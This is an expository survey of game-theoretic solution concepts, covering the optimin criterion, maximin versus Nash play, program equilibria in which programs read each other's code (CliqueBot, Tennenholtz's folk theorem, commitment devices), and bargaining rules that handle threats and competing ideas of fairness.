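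Ismail (2020), in *One for all, all for one*, starts instead from the payoff a player can guarantee. The maximin payoff allows for others harming a player even when this greatly harms themselves, which Ismail considers implausible outside zero-sum games. The optimin criterion assumes that players tacitly agree on a strategy for each and that others depart from the agreement only when they strictly benefit. A player's value from an agreement is the lowest payoff they can receive if they keep to it and others may depart in this way. An agreement meets the criterion if no other agreement raises one player's value without lowering another's.

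Ismail illustrates the criterion with a symmetric game in which players use only pure strategies. Call the three actions A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 5 | 210, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 210 | 95, 95 | 105, 100 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 100, 105 | 100, 100 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose A, which gives each of them 5, and no action guarantees more than 0. An agreement that both play C is not an equilibrium, since either player could gain 5 by switching to B. But the other player would still get 100 after that switch, so the agreement has a value of 100 for both players and is the only one that meets the criterion.

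The criterion agrees with von Neumann's solution in zero-sum games. In other games, an agreement that meets it may be inefficient, because Pareto optimality applies to the worst-case values and not to the payoffs. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a worst-case value of 0 because the other player gains by defecting, so the criterion selects mutual defection. In Chicken, mutual swerving has a worst-case value of only 2 for each driver, and when mixed strategies are included, only the three Nash equilibria meet the criterion.

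Hargreaves Heap and Seven ask whether players who always use their maximin strategy do worse than players who follow a Nash equilibrium. The maximin payoff is only a guaranteed minimum, and two maximin players may get much more than that when they play each other. In Chicken, both swerve and get 6 each, which is more than in the mixed equilibrium but less than the 7 each would get in their favourite pure equilibrium. In the Scheduling Game, they get 3/7 each, the same as in the fully mixed equilibrium, but with less risk. Player 1's equilibrium mix of 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7 yields only 1/7 if player 2 is in slot 2, while the maximin mix yields 3/7 whatever player 2 does.

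Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that when each player has two actions, a pair of maximin strategies can never be better for both players than every Nash equilibrium. It can be when each player has three actions. In one symmetric game of this size, the only Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 5.75. The maximin strategy guarantees 5.5, but two players who both use it get 6.125 each.

To find out how special this is, Hargreaves Heap and Seven change a player's payoffs by amounts that depend only on the other player's action. Such changes leave every best reply, and so every Nash equilibrium, unchanged, but they can greatly alter the prospects for cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, adding 1 to each player's payoff whenever the other player defects raises the mutual defection payoffs to (2, 2), the same as for mutual cooperation. The minimax payoffs also rise to 2. Defecting still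 gives a player exactly one more than cooperating, but the payoffs in every cell now add up to 4, so the players have nothing to gain from cooperation.

Their first theorem shows that, for any Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player game, some change of this kind keeps the equilibrium payoffs fixed and makes each player's minimax payoff equal to their equilibrium payoff. Every pair of maximin strategies then does at least as well as that equilibrium. If both players randomise in the equilibrium and at least one of them has three or more actions, another such change makes a maximin pair strictly better for both. Further theorems give exact conditions for a maximin pair to beat one equilibrium or all of them. The players' incentives alone therefore do not determine how far a Nash payoff lies above minimax.

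These rankings don't depend on exact payoffs, because each holds throughout an open region of the space of payoffs, where small changes leave it intact. Such a region exists for games in which some maximin pair is strictly better for both players than every Nash equilibrium exactly when both players have at least two actions and one has at least three. For the opposite ranking, in which some Nash equilibrium is strictly better for both players than every maximin pair, such a region exists whenever each player has at least two actions, so neither way of playing is better in general.

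The comparison also assumes that Nash players settle on the same equilibrium. No equilibrium gives a player less than their minimax payoff, but players who aim at different equilibria can end up with less. In a game from Hargreaves Heap and Seven with two pure equilibria, players who each choose at random between their two equilibrium strategies average 1.75, below the 2 that maximin guarantees.

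## 1984 to 2010: programs that can reach every efficient payoff above minimax

### Programs that recognise their own copies

No Nash or correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives a player more than the minimax payoff of 1. In 1984 R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario showed in an unpublished article that programs able to read each other's text can earn more. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same program independently and learned of McAfee's article only when his own was about to be printed.

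Howard started from Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so the only possible results are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players should cooperate. Many people find this unconvincing, because neither player's choice affects the other's. Howard replaced the players with programs, for which being alike has an exact meaning, and let each program read the other's text. He credits K. G. Binmore with the idea of letting players inspect each other. Binmore considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

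Programs that run each other to predict what the other will do may never finish. Making players' actions depend directly on each other can also fail to determine a single outcome. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each promise to charge $50 less than any competitor. No pair of prices fits both promises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players promise to match the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions fits.

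Howard's program avoids all this by only comparing texts, as Tennenholtz's later did. Howard called it MIRROR, but it is now usually known as CliqueBot, the name Barasz and colleagues gave it because it cooperates only with the clique of its exact copies.

The hard part was writing a program that recognises a copy of itself. It cannot store its whole text for comparison, because the stored text would have to contain another copy of itself, and so on without end. Howard solved this by writing a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check whether the other program's text begins with the quoted passage and then repeats it in quotation marks, which is true only of an exact copy. His BASIC version has 37 lines: 18 instructions, the same 18 stored as data, and an end marker.

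Howard imagined a tournament between five copies of this program and five programs that always defect, in which every program plays every other once. A defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A copy-matching program gets 2 from each of its four games against copies and 1 from each of its five games against defectors, for a total of 13.

Ariel Rubinstein extended the method to other two-player games in a 1998 book, cited in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). His version uses fixed actions as both targets and punishments.

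### Tennenholtz's theorem and its proof

In 2004 Tennenholtz reinvented the copy-matching program and generalised it to mixed strategies and any number of players. His theorem is that, in any finite game, a payoff profile is the payoff of some program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Some set of mixed strategies produces it, with each player drawing separately and no shared random source.
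- It gives every player at least their minimax payoff.

The theorem assumes that each player submits one program instead of choosing among several at random, and that the programs are written in Tennenholtz's loop-free language.

For the proof, take a two-player game and a target pair of strategies (t₁, t₂) that gives each player at least their minimax payoff. Let m₂ be a strategy with which player 2 minimaxes player 1, and m₁ a strategy with which player 1 minimaxes player 2. Both players submit the same text, which stores all four strategies and gives player i these instructions:

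1. If the other program is identical to this one, play tᵢ.
2. Otherwise, play mᵢ.

The computer passes each program the identity of its player, so one text can give the two players different roles, and the target does not have to be symmetric.

If both players submit this text, the programs match and the players get the target payoffs. Now suppose that player 1 submits something else. Player 2's program finds a mismatch and plays m₂. Player 1's new program can read player 2's text, including the odds in m₂, before it settles on some strategy s₁. But

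u₁(s₁, m₂) ≤ max over s of u₁(s, m₂) = v₁ ≤ u₁(t₁, t₂).

The equality holds because m₂ is a minimax strategy, and the last step holds because the target gives player 1 at least v₁. Player 1 therefore gains nothing by deviating. The same argument applies to player 2, so the two programs are in equilibrium.

Tennenholtz states the converse without proving it. The payoffs of any program equilibrium are feasible in his sense because each program outputs a mixed strategy and the draws are separate. For the other half, suppose that player 1 gets less than v₁ in some program equilibrium. Player 1 could instead submit a program that ignores the other text and plays player 1's maximin strategy. By von Neumann's theorem, this strategy earns at least v₁ against every strategy that player 2's program might output in response. Player 1 would therefore gain by switching, so the original programs were not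 in equilibrium.

### Mutual swerving in Chicken

To support the efficient outcome (6, 6) in Chicken, both players store swerving as the target and daring as the punishment. If player 1 then submits any other program, player 2 dares, and the results are as follows:

| What the deviating program does | Deviator's payoff | Other player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves | 2 | 7 |
| Dares | 0 | 0 |
| Dares with probability q | 2(1 − q) | 7(1 − q) |

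No deviation earns more than 2, so both players do best to keep to the matching program and get 6. Even a program that always swerves, as the matching program would have done, earns its owner only 2, because the other player's program responds to the difference in text, whatever the deviator does.

In the repeated version of Chicken, players had to be patient enough to carry out a punishment that also hurt them. Patience is unnecessary here because each player has already submitted the instruction to punish, and the program will follow it even if daring then lowers its owner's payoff by 2.

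The same program text with a different target supports (7, 2), where Player 2 gets exactly the minimax payoff of 2 and can't get more by deviating. But no program equilibrium gives both drivers 0, since either could submit a program that always swerves and get at least 2.

### A fair lottery without a trusted coin

Tennenholtz's theorem does not reach efficient outcomes that require shared randomness, such as (2, 2) in the Scheduling Game. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the gap with a game in which it is best for exactly one player to give way:

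| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player always does better by fighting, so the minimax payoff is 2 and the only correlated equilibrium gives (2, 2). If each player independently fights with probability p, each expects 2p² + 10p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 3⅛ at p = 5/8. If a shared coin toss decided who gives way, each player would expect 5. Kalai and colleagues also report 3⅛ and 5 for a version of the game with two ways to fight.

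Kalai and colleagues study commitment devices, such as programs, contracts or lawyers, that choose an action for their owner based on the other player's device. For any finite two-player game, they construct a single set of devices whose equilibria yield every individually rational payoff profile that players could produce with shared randomness. In these equilibria, players may choose their devices at random. Commitment is voluntary, so a player can instead pick an action directly, and the other player's device cannot see that action.

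Each device in the construction has three parts: a plan that assigns a probability to every cell of the payoff table, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans are the same, the devices add their numbers, drop the whole part of the sum, and use the remainder to pick a cell with the planned probabilities. If the plans differ or either player declines to commit, both players' fallback actions apply.

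In the Scheduling Game, the plan could be to meet in slot 1 if the remainder is below 0.5 and in slot 2 otherwise. If player 1 submits 0.3 and player 2 submits 0.9, the sum is 1.2. Dropping the whole part leaves a remainder of 0.2, so they meet in slot 1. In equilibrium, each player picks a number uniformly at random and draws a fallback action from the mix that minimaxes the other player. Neither player can bias the result, because the remainder is uniformly random as long as the other player's number is. A player who submits a different plan faces the minimax mix and can expect at most 3/7, compared with 2 from the lottery.

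Tennenholtz's programs could run the same lottery with a small change to his language. Each player would write a random number into the program before submitting it, and the programs would compare their texts except for this number. A program that read the other's number and adjusted its own would need extra instructions, so it would fail the comparison and trigger the punishment. Tennenholtz mentions mixtures of programs only as a subject for further study.

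The numbers must stay hidden while the players are still choosing. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, two players dispute a single item. Whoever gets it receives 3 and the other receives 2, but both receive 0 if they fail to settle. They sign a contract and each seals a 1 or a 2 in an envelope. Player 1 gets the item if the numbers match, and player 2 gets it if they differ. A player who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability has an expected payoff of 2.5 whatever the other does, but a player who saw the other's number first could always win. Cryptography can replace the envelopes. Each player openly submits a large integer that the other cannot feasibly factor, where having two or three prime factors encodes the choice, and reveals the factors afterwards.

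An even lottery needs only two possible numbers, but covering every individually rational payoff of a game generally requires an infinite set of devices. Kalai and colleagues show that, for games with rational payoffs, a finite set is enough only if the feasible, individually rational payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. For any n, a finite set of devices still lets players hold every lottery whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n.

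Players can also use devices to share private information. Kalai and colleagues imagine two players who must both be present to dig up a treasure, which is equally likely to be in any of three places. Player 1 lives at the first place and player 2 at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is at their own home. Without communicating, they can find it at most two times in three. They can always find it if each has a "stubborn" device, which keeps the player at home, and a "flexible" one, which sends the player to the other's home if the other is stubborn and to the third place if the other is also flexible. Each player chooses the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at their own home. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the general result to games with private information, where an outcome must not only be feasible and individually rational but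 also give players no reason to misrepresent what they know.

### Three or more players

Tennenholtz's program for many players checks the other programs in order and punishes the owner of the first one that differs. This is enough for an equilibrium, which requires only that no player gains by deviating alone. A group that deviates together may do better, because the program punishes only one of its members.

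Programs can support some payoffs that repeated play cannot. In Fudenberg and Maskin's matching game, three players score only if their actions all match. Equilibrium payoffs in repeated play cannot fall below 1/4, but a program equilibrium can give every player 0. Suppose the programs have two players choose one action and the third choose the other. If anyone deviates, the remaining two programs choose different actions, so the deviator still gets 0. The punishers also get 0, but in a program game they need no incentive to punish.

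With more than two players, the proof that no one gets less than minimax cannot rely on von Neumann's theorem, which covers only two. In the earlier example, two guards try to catch player 1 at one of two doors. If the guards randomize independently, her minimax payoff is 3/4, but she can secure only 1/2 without knowing what they will do. In Tennenholtz's language she can always get at least 3/4. A program in that language can make only a limited number of comparisons, so player 1 can write one whose text matches none of the guards' tests. The guards' programs respond the same way to every such text, and her best reply to that response earns at least 3/4 by the definition of minimax.

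A richer language could remove this protection. If the guards' programs could calculate from player 1's program how likely it is to choose each door, both guards could go to the more likely one. Player 1 would then get at most 1/2, even though the guards share no coin. With three or more players, the lowest possible equilibrium payoff therefore depends on how much programs can determine from one another's text.

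Kalai and colleagues say that their method also extends to more players, with the punishers using a joint lottery to coordinate their actions. In the guards' case, this would again lower the bound from 3/4 to 1/2. More outcomes then count as individually rational, because players can threaten one another with harsher punishments.

### In what sense minimax is safe

In a two-player program game, a program that always plays the maximin strategy secures the minimax payoff, but only on average. In the Scheduling Game, if player 2 always goes to slot 3, player 1's maximin program earns 1 with probability 3/7 and 0 otherwise.

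The random draw must also happen after player 1 submits the program. If player 1 draws a slot earlier, the program's text reveals the slot and the guarantee is lost. A program that uses a pseudorandom number generator has the same weakness if its text reveals the starting value. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each program a private random sequence as an extra input. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a deterministic program is safe enough, because a player can secure the minimax payoff with a single action, defecting in the first game and swerving in the second.

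Punishers face the same problem. The devices in Kalai and colleagues' model output a definite action, so a player who needs to randomize the punishment has to draw the action in advance. A deviator's device that could read the draw might then escape the punishment. In the game with two ways to fight, for example, it would earn 3 instead of the minimax payoff of 2. Kalai and colleagues exclude devices that can react to the draw. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this problem because they output a mixed strategy, and the draw comes afterwards.

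Tennenholtz also notes that real computers can represent probabilities only to limited precision. With eight binary digits, the best approximation to player 1's maximin strategy in the Scheduling Game uses probabilities of 37/256, 110/256 and 109/256. It guarantees 109/256 (about 0.426), slightly less than the exact strategy's 3/7 (about 0.429).

A program that supports cooperation may guarantee its owner less than the maximin program does. This doesn't happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where CliqueBot defects against every program except its copies and so always gets at least 1. In Chicken, the matching program punishes by daring, and its owner gets 0 if the other driver also dares. If it swerved after a mismatch instead, its owner would be sure of at least 2, but the other player could then submit a program that dares and get 7.

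A milder punishment does better on both counts. Suppose the program dares with probability 1/7 after a mismatch. A deviator who dares expects 7 × 6/7 = 6, and one who swerves expects less, so (6, 6) is still an equilibrium. The program now guarantees its owner 12/7 (about 1.7). If both players aim at (6, 6) but their texts accidentally differ, each expects about 5.5 instead of 0. Tennenholtz's proof uses full minimax punishment because it has to work for every target. At (7, 2), for instance, player 2 gets only 2 and would gain by deviating unless the punishment is to dare with certainty.

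### Too many equilibria and too strict a match

The theorem allows both good and bad outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these include (2, 2), (1, 1) and the lopsided (1, 2.5), and the theorem gives the players no way to choose among them.

Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two doing this without talking, but think it fairly likely if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. They also suggest designing devices that support only efficient or fair outcomes. In *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) addresses this kind of problem and proves that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency.

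Players who agree on an outcome may still fail to reach it, because the texts of their programs must match exactly. Howard pointed out that adding a few spaces to his program produces a variant that recognises its own copies but not the original. If such a change split the five copies in his tournament into groups of three and two, their scores would fall from 13 to 11 and 10 respectively. If all five differed, each would score 9, the same as the programs that always defect.

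Copy-matching programs also defect against each other when they are written in different languages, as with the C++ and Python programs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Caspar Oesterheld gives another example in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview on the AXRP podcast. One programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The programs defect even though their rules mean the same thing. Players can avoid this by agreeing on the code beforehand, but Oesterheld thinks this is much harder when they write complicated programs independently and at different times.

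Howard suggested comparing only the part of each program that deals with the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest could differ. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* defines a program that recognises similar programs as well as exact copies. Barasz and colleagues consider a list of acceptable texts, but whoever writes it must already know which programs will cooperate in return. They prefer programs that reason about each other's behaviour instead of comparing text. With any looser test, there remains what Howard called the "genuine problem" of cooperating with more kinds of program without letting some of them exploit the cooperation.

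## 2009 to 2022: choosing among efficient outcomes under threats

### A target without a choice

Programs that read each other can support every efficient outcome at or above the minimax point, but that standard does not specify which one. In Chicken, for instance, (7, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 7) all meet it.

The usual way to choose is to fix a disagreement point, meaning the payoffs the players assume they would get without an agreement, and to divide the gains over it. The minimax point is an obvious candidate. The arithmetic is easiest when payoffs are transferable, so that players can hand them over one for one, like money. The efficient outcomes are then all the ways of dividing s, the largest total in the payoff table. Splitting the gains equally from a disagreement point (d₁, d₂) gives player 1

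d₁ + ½(s − d₁ − d₂) = ½s + ½(d₁ − d₂).

Only the difference between the players' disagreement payoffs affects the result. In a symmetric game such as Chicken, every disagreement point that gives both players the same payoff leads to the equal split, so the choice of point matters mainly in asymmetric games.

### Freaky Fairness and its correction

In 2009 Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote as cousin_it on the online forum LessWrong, published a program called Freaky Fairness that turns minimax payoffs into a division for any number of players. benelliott (2011), in *Freaky unfairness*, restates its steps:

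1. For every group of players, calculate the security level, the largest total payoff that the group can guarantee whatever the others do.
2. Check which of the other players submitted exact copies of this program.
3. If all of them did, play the outcome with the highest total and make payments so that everyone receives their Shapley value.
4. If anyone did not, join the remaining copies in holding the group of outsiders to its security level.

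Slepnev calculated security levels in mixed strategies. With fixed actions, a group's maximin and minimax payoffs can differ, and the choice between them could determine who owes money to whom.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in a 1953 paper. If players join a group one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the amount by which their arrival raises the group's security level, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. With two players, player 1 adds v₁ when arriving first and s − v₂ when arriving second. The average is ½s + ½(v₁ − v₂), which is an equal split of the gains over the minimax point. Tennenholtz's method was to match copies and punish everyone else, and Slepnev added a way to calculate the target.

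Slepnev claimed that no group of players could gain by deviating together from Freaky Fairness, which would make the program a strong Nash equilibrium. benelliott refuted this with a game in which three players each nominate someone, possibly themselves. Anyone with at least two nominations wins $300, and if each player gets exactly one, nobody wins. One player alone cannot guarantee any money, but any two can guarantee $300 by both nominating the same one of them. By symmetry, each player's Shapley value is $100. If one player deviates, the other two share the prize and the deviator gets nothing. But if two players deviate, they can take $150 each, whatever the remaining copy of Freaky Fairness does.

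Slepnev's proof had assumed that the Shapley value gives every group at least its security level, but no division could do that in this game. Each of the three pairs would need $300, and since every player belongs to two pairs, the payoffs would have to add up to $450. The core of a game is the set of divisions that give every group at least what it can guarantee, so this game's core is empty. Slepnev accepted the correction.

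The error matters only when players deviate jointly. Freaky Fairness is still efficient and, as a discussion under *Freaky unfairness* concluded, still an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone gets no more than their security level, and the Shapley value never gives them less than that. The error does not affect two-player games, where the core always contains the equal split. In larger games with a non-empty core, the program works as Slepnev claimed if the Shapley value lies in the core. If it doesn't, benelliott suggests using a division that is in the core instead. When the core is empty, no program can rule out profitable joint deviations, because in any outcome some group gets less than it could guarantee itself, and its members can switch to programs that secure the larger amount.

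Slepnev also tried a rule that used only the shape of the Pareto frontier, giving each player bargaining power in inverse proportion to the range of their payoffs along it. Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, pointed out a flaw. Suppose the efficient outcomes are all the divisions of 10, and such a rule picks (5, 5). If player 1 gains an extra action that yields (6, 1) whatever player 2 does, the frontier stays the same, because 6 and 1 sum to less than 10. The rule still gives player 1 only 5, so player 1 would do better to ignore it and take 6. Slepnev concluded that a rule that depends only on the Pareto frontier cannot give players a reason to adopt it.

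Dividing the gains from the minimax point passes this test, because the extra action raises player 1's minimax payoff to 6. The Pareto meet minimum (PMM) depends only on the frontier, so it can be lower than what a player can secure alone, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### What a threat costs the player who makes it

The minimax point does less well when punishing is expensive. Suppose that player 2 alone chooses between peace, which pays (5, 5), and damage, which pays (1, 4). Player 1 has no choice to make but can pay player 2. The largest total is 10, and the division depends on the disagreement point:

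| Disagreement point | Payoffs at that point | Gains to split | Resulting division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax point | (1, 5) | 4 | (3, 7) |
| Nash's threat point | (1, 4) | 5 | (3.5, 6.5) |
| Nash equilibrium | (5, 5) | 0 | (5, 5) |

The minimax point combines player 1's payoff from damage with player 2's payoff from peace, but player 2 cannot bring about both at once. If talks fail and player 2 carries out the threat, player 2 gets 4, but the calculation uses 5 as player 2's payoff.

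John Nash set the disagreement point differently. The RAND paper *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives a single solution both from axioms and from a model of negotiation. The published article of the same title (Nash, 1953) extends his earlier theory of bargaining to situations where threats can matter. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) explain how his method works with transferable payoffs. Each player first commits to a threat, a strategy to use if negotiations fail. The payoffs from the two threats form the disagreement point, and the players then maximise their total payoff and split the gains equally.

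Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs, u₁ − u₂, matters, so player 1 chooses a threat to maximize it and player 2 chooses one to minimize it. This is a zero-sum game, so by von Neumann's theorem it has a value, δ. Player 1 gets ½s + ½δ and player 2 gets ½s − ½δ. In the example, the difference is 0 under peace and −3 under damage, so player 2 threatens damage, δ is −3, and the division is (3.5, 6.5).

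Suppose damage reduces player 2's own payoff by c instead of by 1. The minimax point is still (1, 5), so the division based on it is (3, 7) however large c is. Nash's division is (3 + c/2, 7 − c/2) as long as c is below 4. At c = 4 the threat would hurt both players equally and gives player 2 no advantage, so the division is (5, 5), and it stays the same for any higher c.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, make the same comparison with two games in which player 1 can cut player 2's payoff from 2 to 0. In one game, doing so does not lower player 1's own payoff, and in the other it is ruinous for player 1. Security levels lead to (3, 1) in both games. Nash's method gives (3, 1) when the threat is harmless to player 1 and (2, 2) when it is ruinous. As Kohlberg and Neyman report, Shapley wrote in 1953 that security levels do not distinguish threats that damage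 one side from threats that damage both.

Nash's division never gives a player less than their minimax payoff. If player 1 uses the strategy that secures v₁ as a threat, then u₁ is at least v₁ on average and u₂ is at most s − u₁, so u₁ − u₂ is at least 2v₁ − s on average. Therefore δ is at least 2v₁ − s, and player 1's share, ½s + ½δ, is at least v₁. The minimax payoff is thus still a lower bound on any acceptable division, even though the minimax point is a poor starting point for the division.

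The candidates sometimes agree, as in Kalai and Kalai's example of two hot-dog sellers who each choose between a beach and an airport. If both choose the beach, they earn 50 and 100. That outcome is the only Nash equilibrium, and its payoffs are also the minimax point and Nash's threat point, because each seller's most profitable location is also the one that most hurts the other. The highest total is 240, reached when the less efficient seller goes to the airport, and every method divides it as (95, 145).

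For more than two players, John Harsanyi replaced each group's security level with the largest difference it can guarantee between its total payoff and everyone else's. In the $300 game, his method also gives each player $100. Accounting for the cost of threats therefore does not solve the problem of joint deviations, which arises from the game, not from how the players divide the prize.

### Should a new threat pay?

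Nash's method assumes that players can bind themselves to carry out threats they would later regret, which programs can do. But Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, objects that the method rewards players for inventing new ways to hurt each other. If player 1 gains a costless option that player 2 would pay $1,000 to avoid, δ rises by 1,000 and player 1 can demand another $500. Splitting from the minimax point has the same effect.

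Diffractor instead proposes using a Nash equilibrium, or preferably a correlated equilibrium, as the disagreement point, so that each player's fallback is a best response to the other's. In the example above, Player 2 would not choose damage if talks failed, so threatening it gains Player 2 nothing and the division stays at (5, 5). However, a game can have many equilibria. In Chicken with transferable payoffs, falling back on (7, 2) leads to a division of (8.5, 3.5), falling back on (2, 7) leads to (3.5, 8.5), and falling back on the mixed equilibrium leads to (6, 6). Diffractor calls the proposal unsatisfying because the players have to agree on an equilibrium before they can agree on a division. With more than two players, it is also unclear what a group's fallback should be, because that depends on whether the others cooperate among themselves.

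The dispute is about an axiom that Kalai and Kalai use to justify Nash's division, that a player should never lose by having more options. Diffractor rejects it using a version of Chicken. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, any sensible opponent will swerve. If the car does have a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that the driver swerve some of the time.

Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom with an example of two neighbours, players 1 and 2, who share a lawn. If exactly one waters it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. Otherwise both get 0. If they can pay each other, (3, 3) seems fair. Now suppose player 2's sprinkler breaks. Player 1 would still choose to water, so if the players fall back on equilibrium play, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 5. Each player would then want to be the first to break their own sprinkler. Nash's division is (3, 3) whether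 or not player 2's sprinkler works, because player 1 can threaten to let the grass die.

Player 2 could walk away and wait for player 1 to water, but player 1 could also walk away after irrevocably instructing the gardener to water only if player 2 pays 4. Player 1 would then get a payoff of 5 and player 2 a payoff of 1. Kalai and Kalai see the value as a balance between these commitments, but they concede that (1, 5) may be more reasonable if player 1 owns the lawn and player 2 merely enjoys the view. One rule therefore rewards players for gaining threats while the other rewards them for giving up their own options, and the payoff table isn't enough to determine which matters more.

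A commenter on Diffractor's post gave another argument for threats. A player who can choose any policy in advance should be free to choose one that goes straight if bargaining fails, and that policy may give the highest payoff. The commenter added that basing the fallback on equilibrium gives players a reason to alter their preferences before they bargain, though other methods may also do this.

### Meeting an unfair demand

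Even a well-founded rule helps only if both players follow it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, asks what players should do when they honestly disagree about what is fair. The idea came from a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players can read each other's code. If both cooperate in every round, each gets 12. If both defect in every round, each gets 8. If one player defects once and the other always cooperates, the defector gets 14 and the cooperator gets 9.

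A player who accepts anything above 8 gives others a reason to offer only the 9. But a player who rejects everything except (12, 12) gets 8 when facing someone who sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other player also gets less than they would from the fair one. In this example, the players could settle on (10, 11). The second player then gets less than the 12 that the first considers fair, and the first gets less than the 11 that the second considers fair, so neither profits by claiming more.

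In practice, each player would prepare a list of increasingly unfair outcomes, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), in which every concession also leaves the other player worse off. If the lists have no outcome in common, both players fall back on the Nash equilibrium. The other player must be worse off even after taking their alternatives into account. For example, a buyer who gets only half the goods at a low price loses nothing if the shop next door will sell the other half on the same terms.

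A reader's comment on the post gave a version that uses probabilities. Chicken shows how it works. Suppose player 1 thinks that (6, 6) is fair, and player 2 demands 7 by insisting on daring while player 1 swerves. Player 1 can hold player 2 to 2 by daring. If player 1 gives way with probability p, player 2 expects at most

7p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 5p,

which is less than 6 whenever p is below 0.8. Demanding 7 then pays less than accepting the fair outcome. More generally, if the fair payoff is f, the demand is D and refusal holds the other player to m, the probability of giving way must be below (f − m)/(D − m). A smaller demand calls for fewer refusals. If player 2 asks for 6.5, player 1 can give way almost 89% of the time.

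Refusing carries the same risk as the punishments in Tennenholtz's construction. If player 2 also dares, both get 0, and player 1's expected payoff is only 2p, which is less than 1.6, instead of the 2 that swerving guarantees.

Using the minimax payoff for m departs from Yudkowsky, whose fallback is the Nash equilibrium. The two coincide in his example, where mutual defection gives both the equilibrium and minimax payoffs. In Chicken, falling back on the mixed equilibrium would leave player 2 with 14/3, and player 1 could give way at most 4/7 of the time (about 57%). Falling back on the equilibrium that pays (2, 7) would not deter player 2, who would get 7 either way. A harsher fallback lets a player be more accommodating, but it relies on the kind of threat that Yudkowsky meant his rule to resist.

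The threshold also depends on who else is playing. If one driver in ten always gives way, the others must give way less than 78% of the time to keep the demand for 7 unprofitable. Yudkowsky similarly argued in the discussion that concessions must carry a large enough penalty that a few exploitable players do not tempt everyone else to ask for more.

Stuart Armstrong replied with a rule that wastes less: each player gets what the other thinks they deserve. In the example, the player who favours (12, 12) gets 11 and the other gets 12, which is better for both than (10, 11). Neither can gain by claiming more, because a player's claim affects only the other's payoff. Another commenter objected that this leaves players with no reason to be generous and lets them threaten to lower their estimate of what the other deserves without losing anything themselves. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a player who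 understates the other's fair share also loses something. A third commenter found that if both players choose their lists to suit themselves, the penalties shrink and the result approaches Armstrong's.

### Nonexploited bargaining

Yudkowsky assumed that each player already had a notion of fairness and described the procedure only informally. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) introduces a series of posts by Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon that makes the procedure precise. Each player specifies a fair set, which is the set of outcomes in which they do not consider themselves exploited. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in every player's fair set.

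Players' fair sets may have no outcome in common, so *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* restricts what players may specify. Each player must name at least one acceptable response to any strategies the others might use. The acceptable responses must form a convex set and must not change abruptly as the others' strategies change. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one outcome in which each player finds their own strategy acceptable given the others' strategies. These outcomes form a closed and bounded set, so one can maximise player 1's payoff over it, then player 2's among the outcomes that remain, and so on. The outcomes that remain after the last player's turn are Pareto-optimal within the set.

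The examples use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If each player rejects any outcome that gives the other a higher payoff, the only outcomes acceptable to both are those in which they cooperate with the same probability. The best of these is full cooperation, which gives each player a payoff of 1.

Now suppose that each thinks they should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, for payoffs of 1.1 to themselves and 0.8 to the other. For every unit by which they fall short of 1.1, they reduce what they will let the other have by 0.1. Player 1 therefore accepts an outcome only if

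u₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u₁),

and player 2 applies the same condition with the roles exchanged. The best outcome that satisfies both has u₁ = u₂ = 0.69/0.9, or about 0.77, with each player cooperating about 77% of the time. They lose less than a quarter of the gains from cooperation even though their claims are incompatible. Armstrong's rule would have given them 0.8 each.

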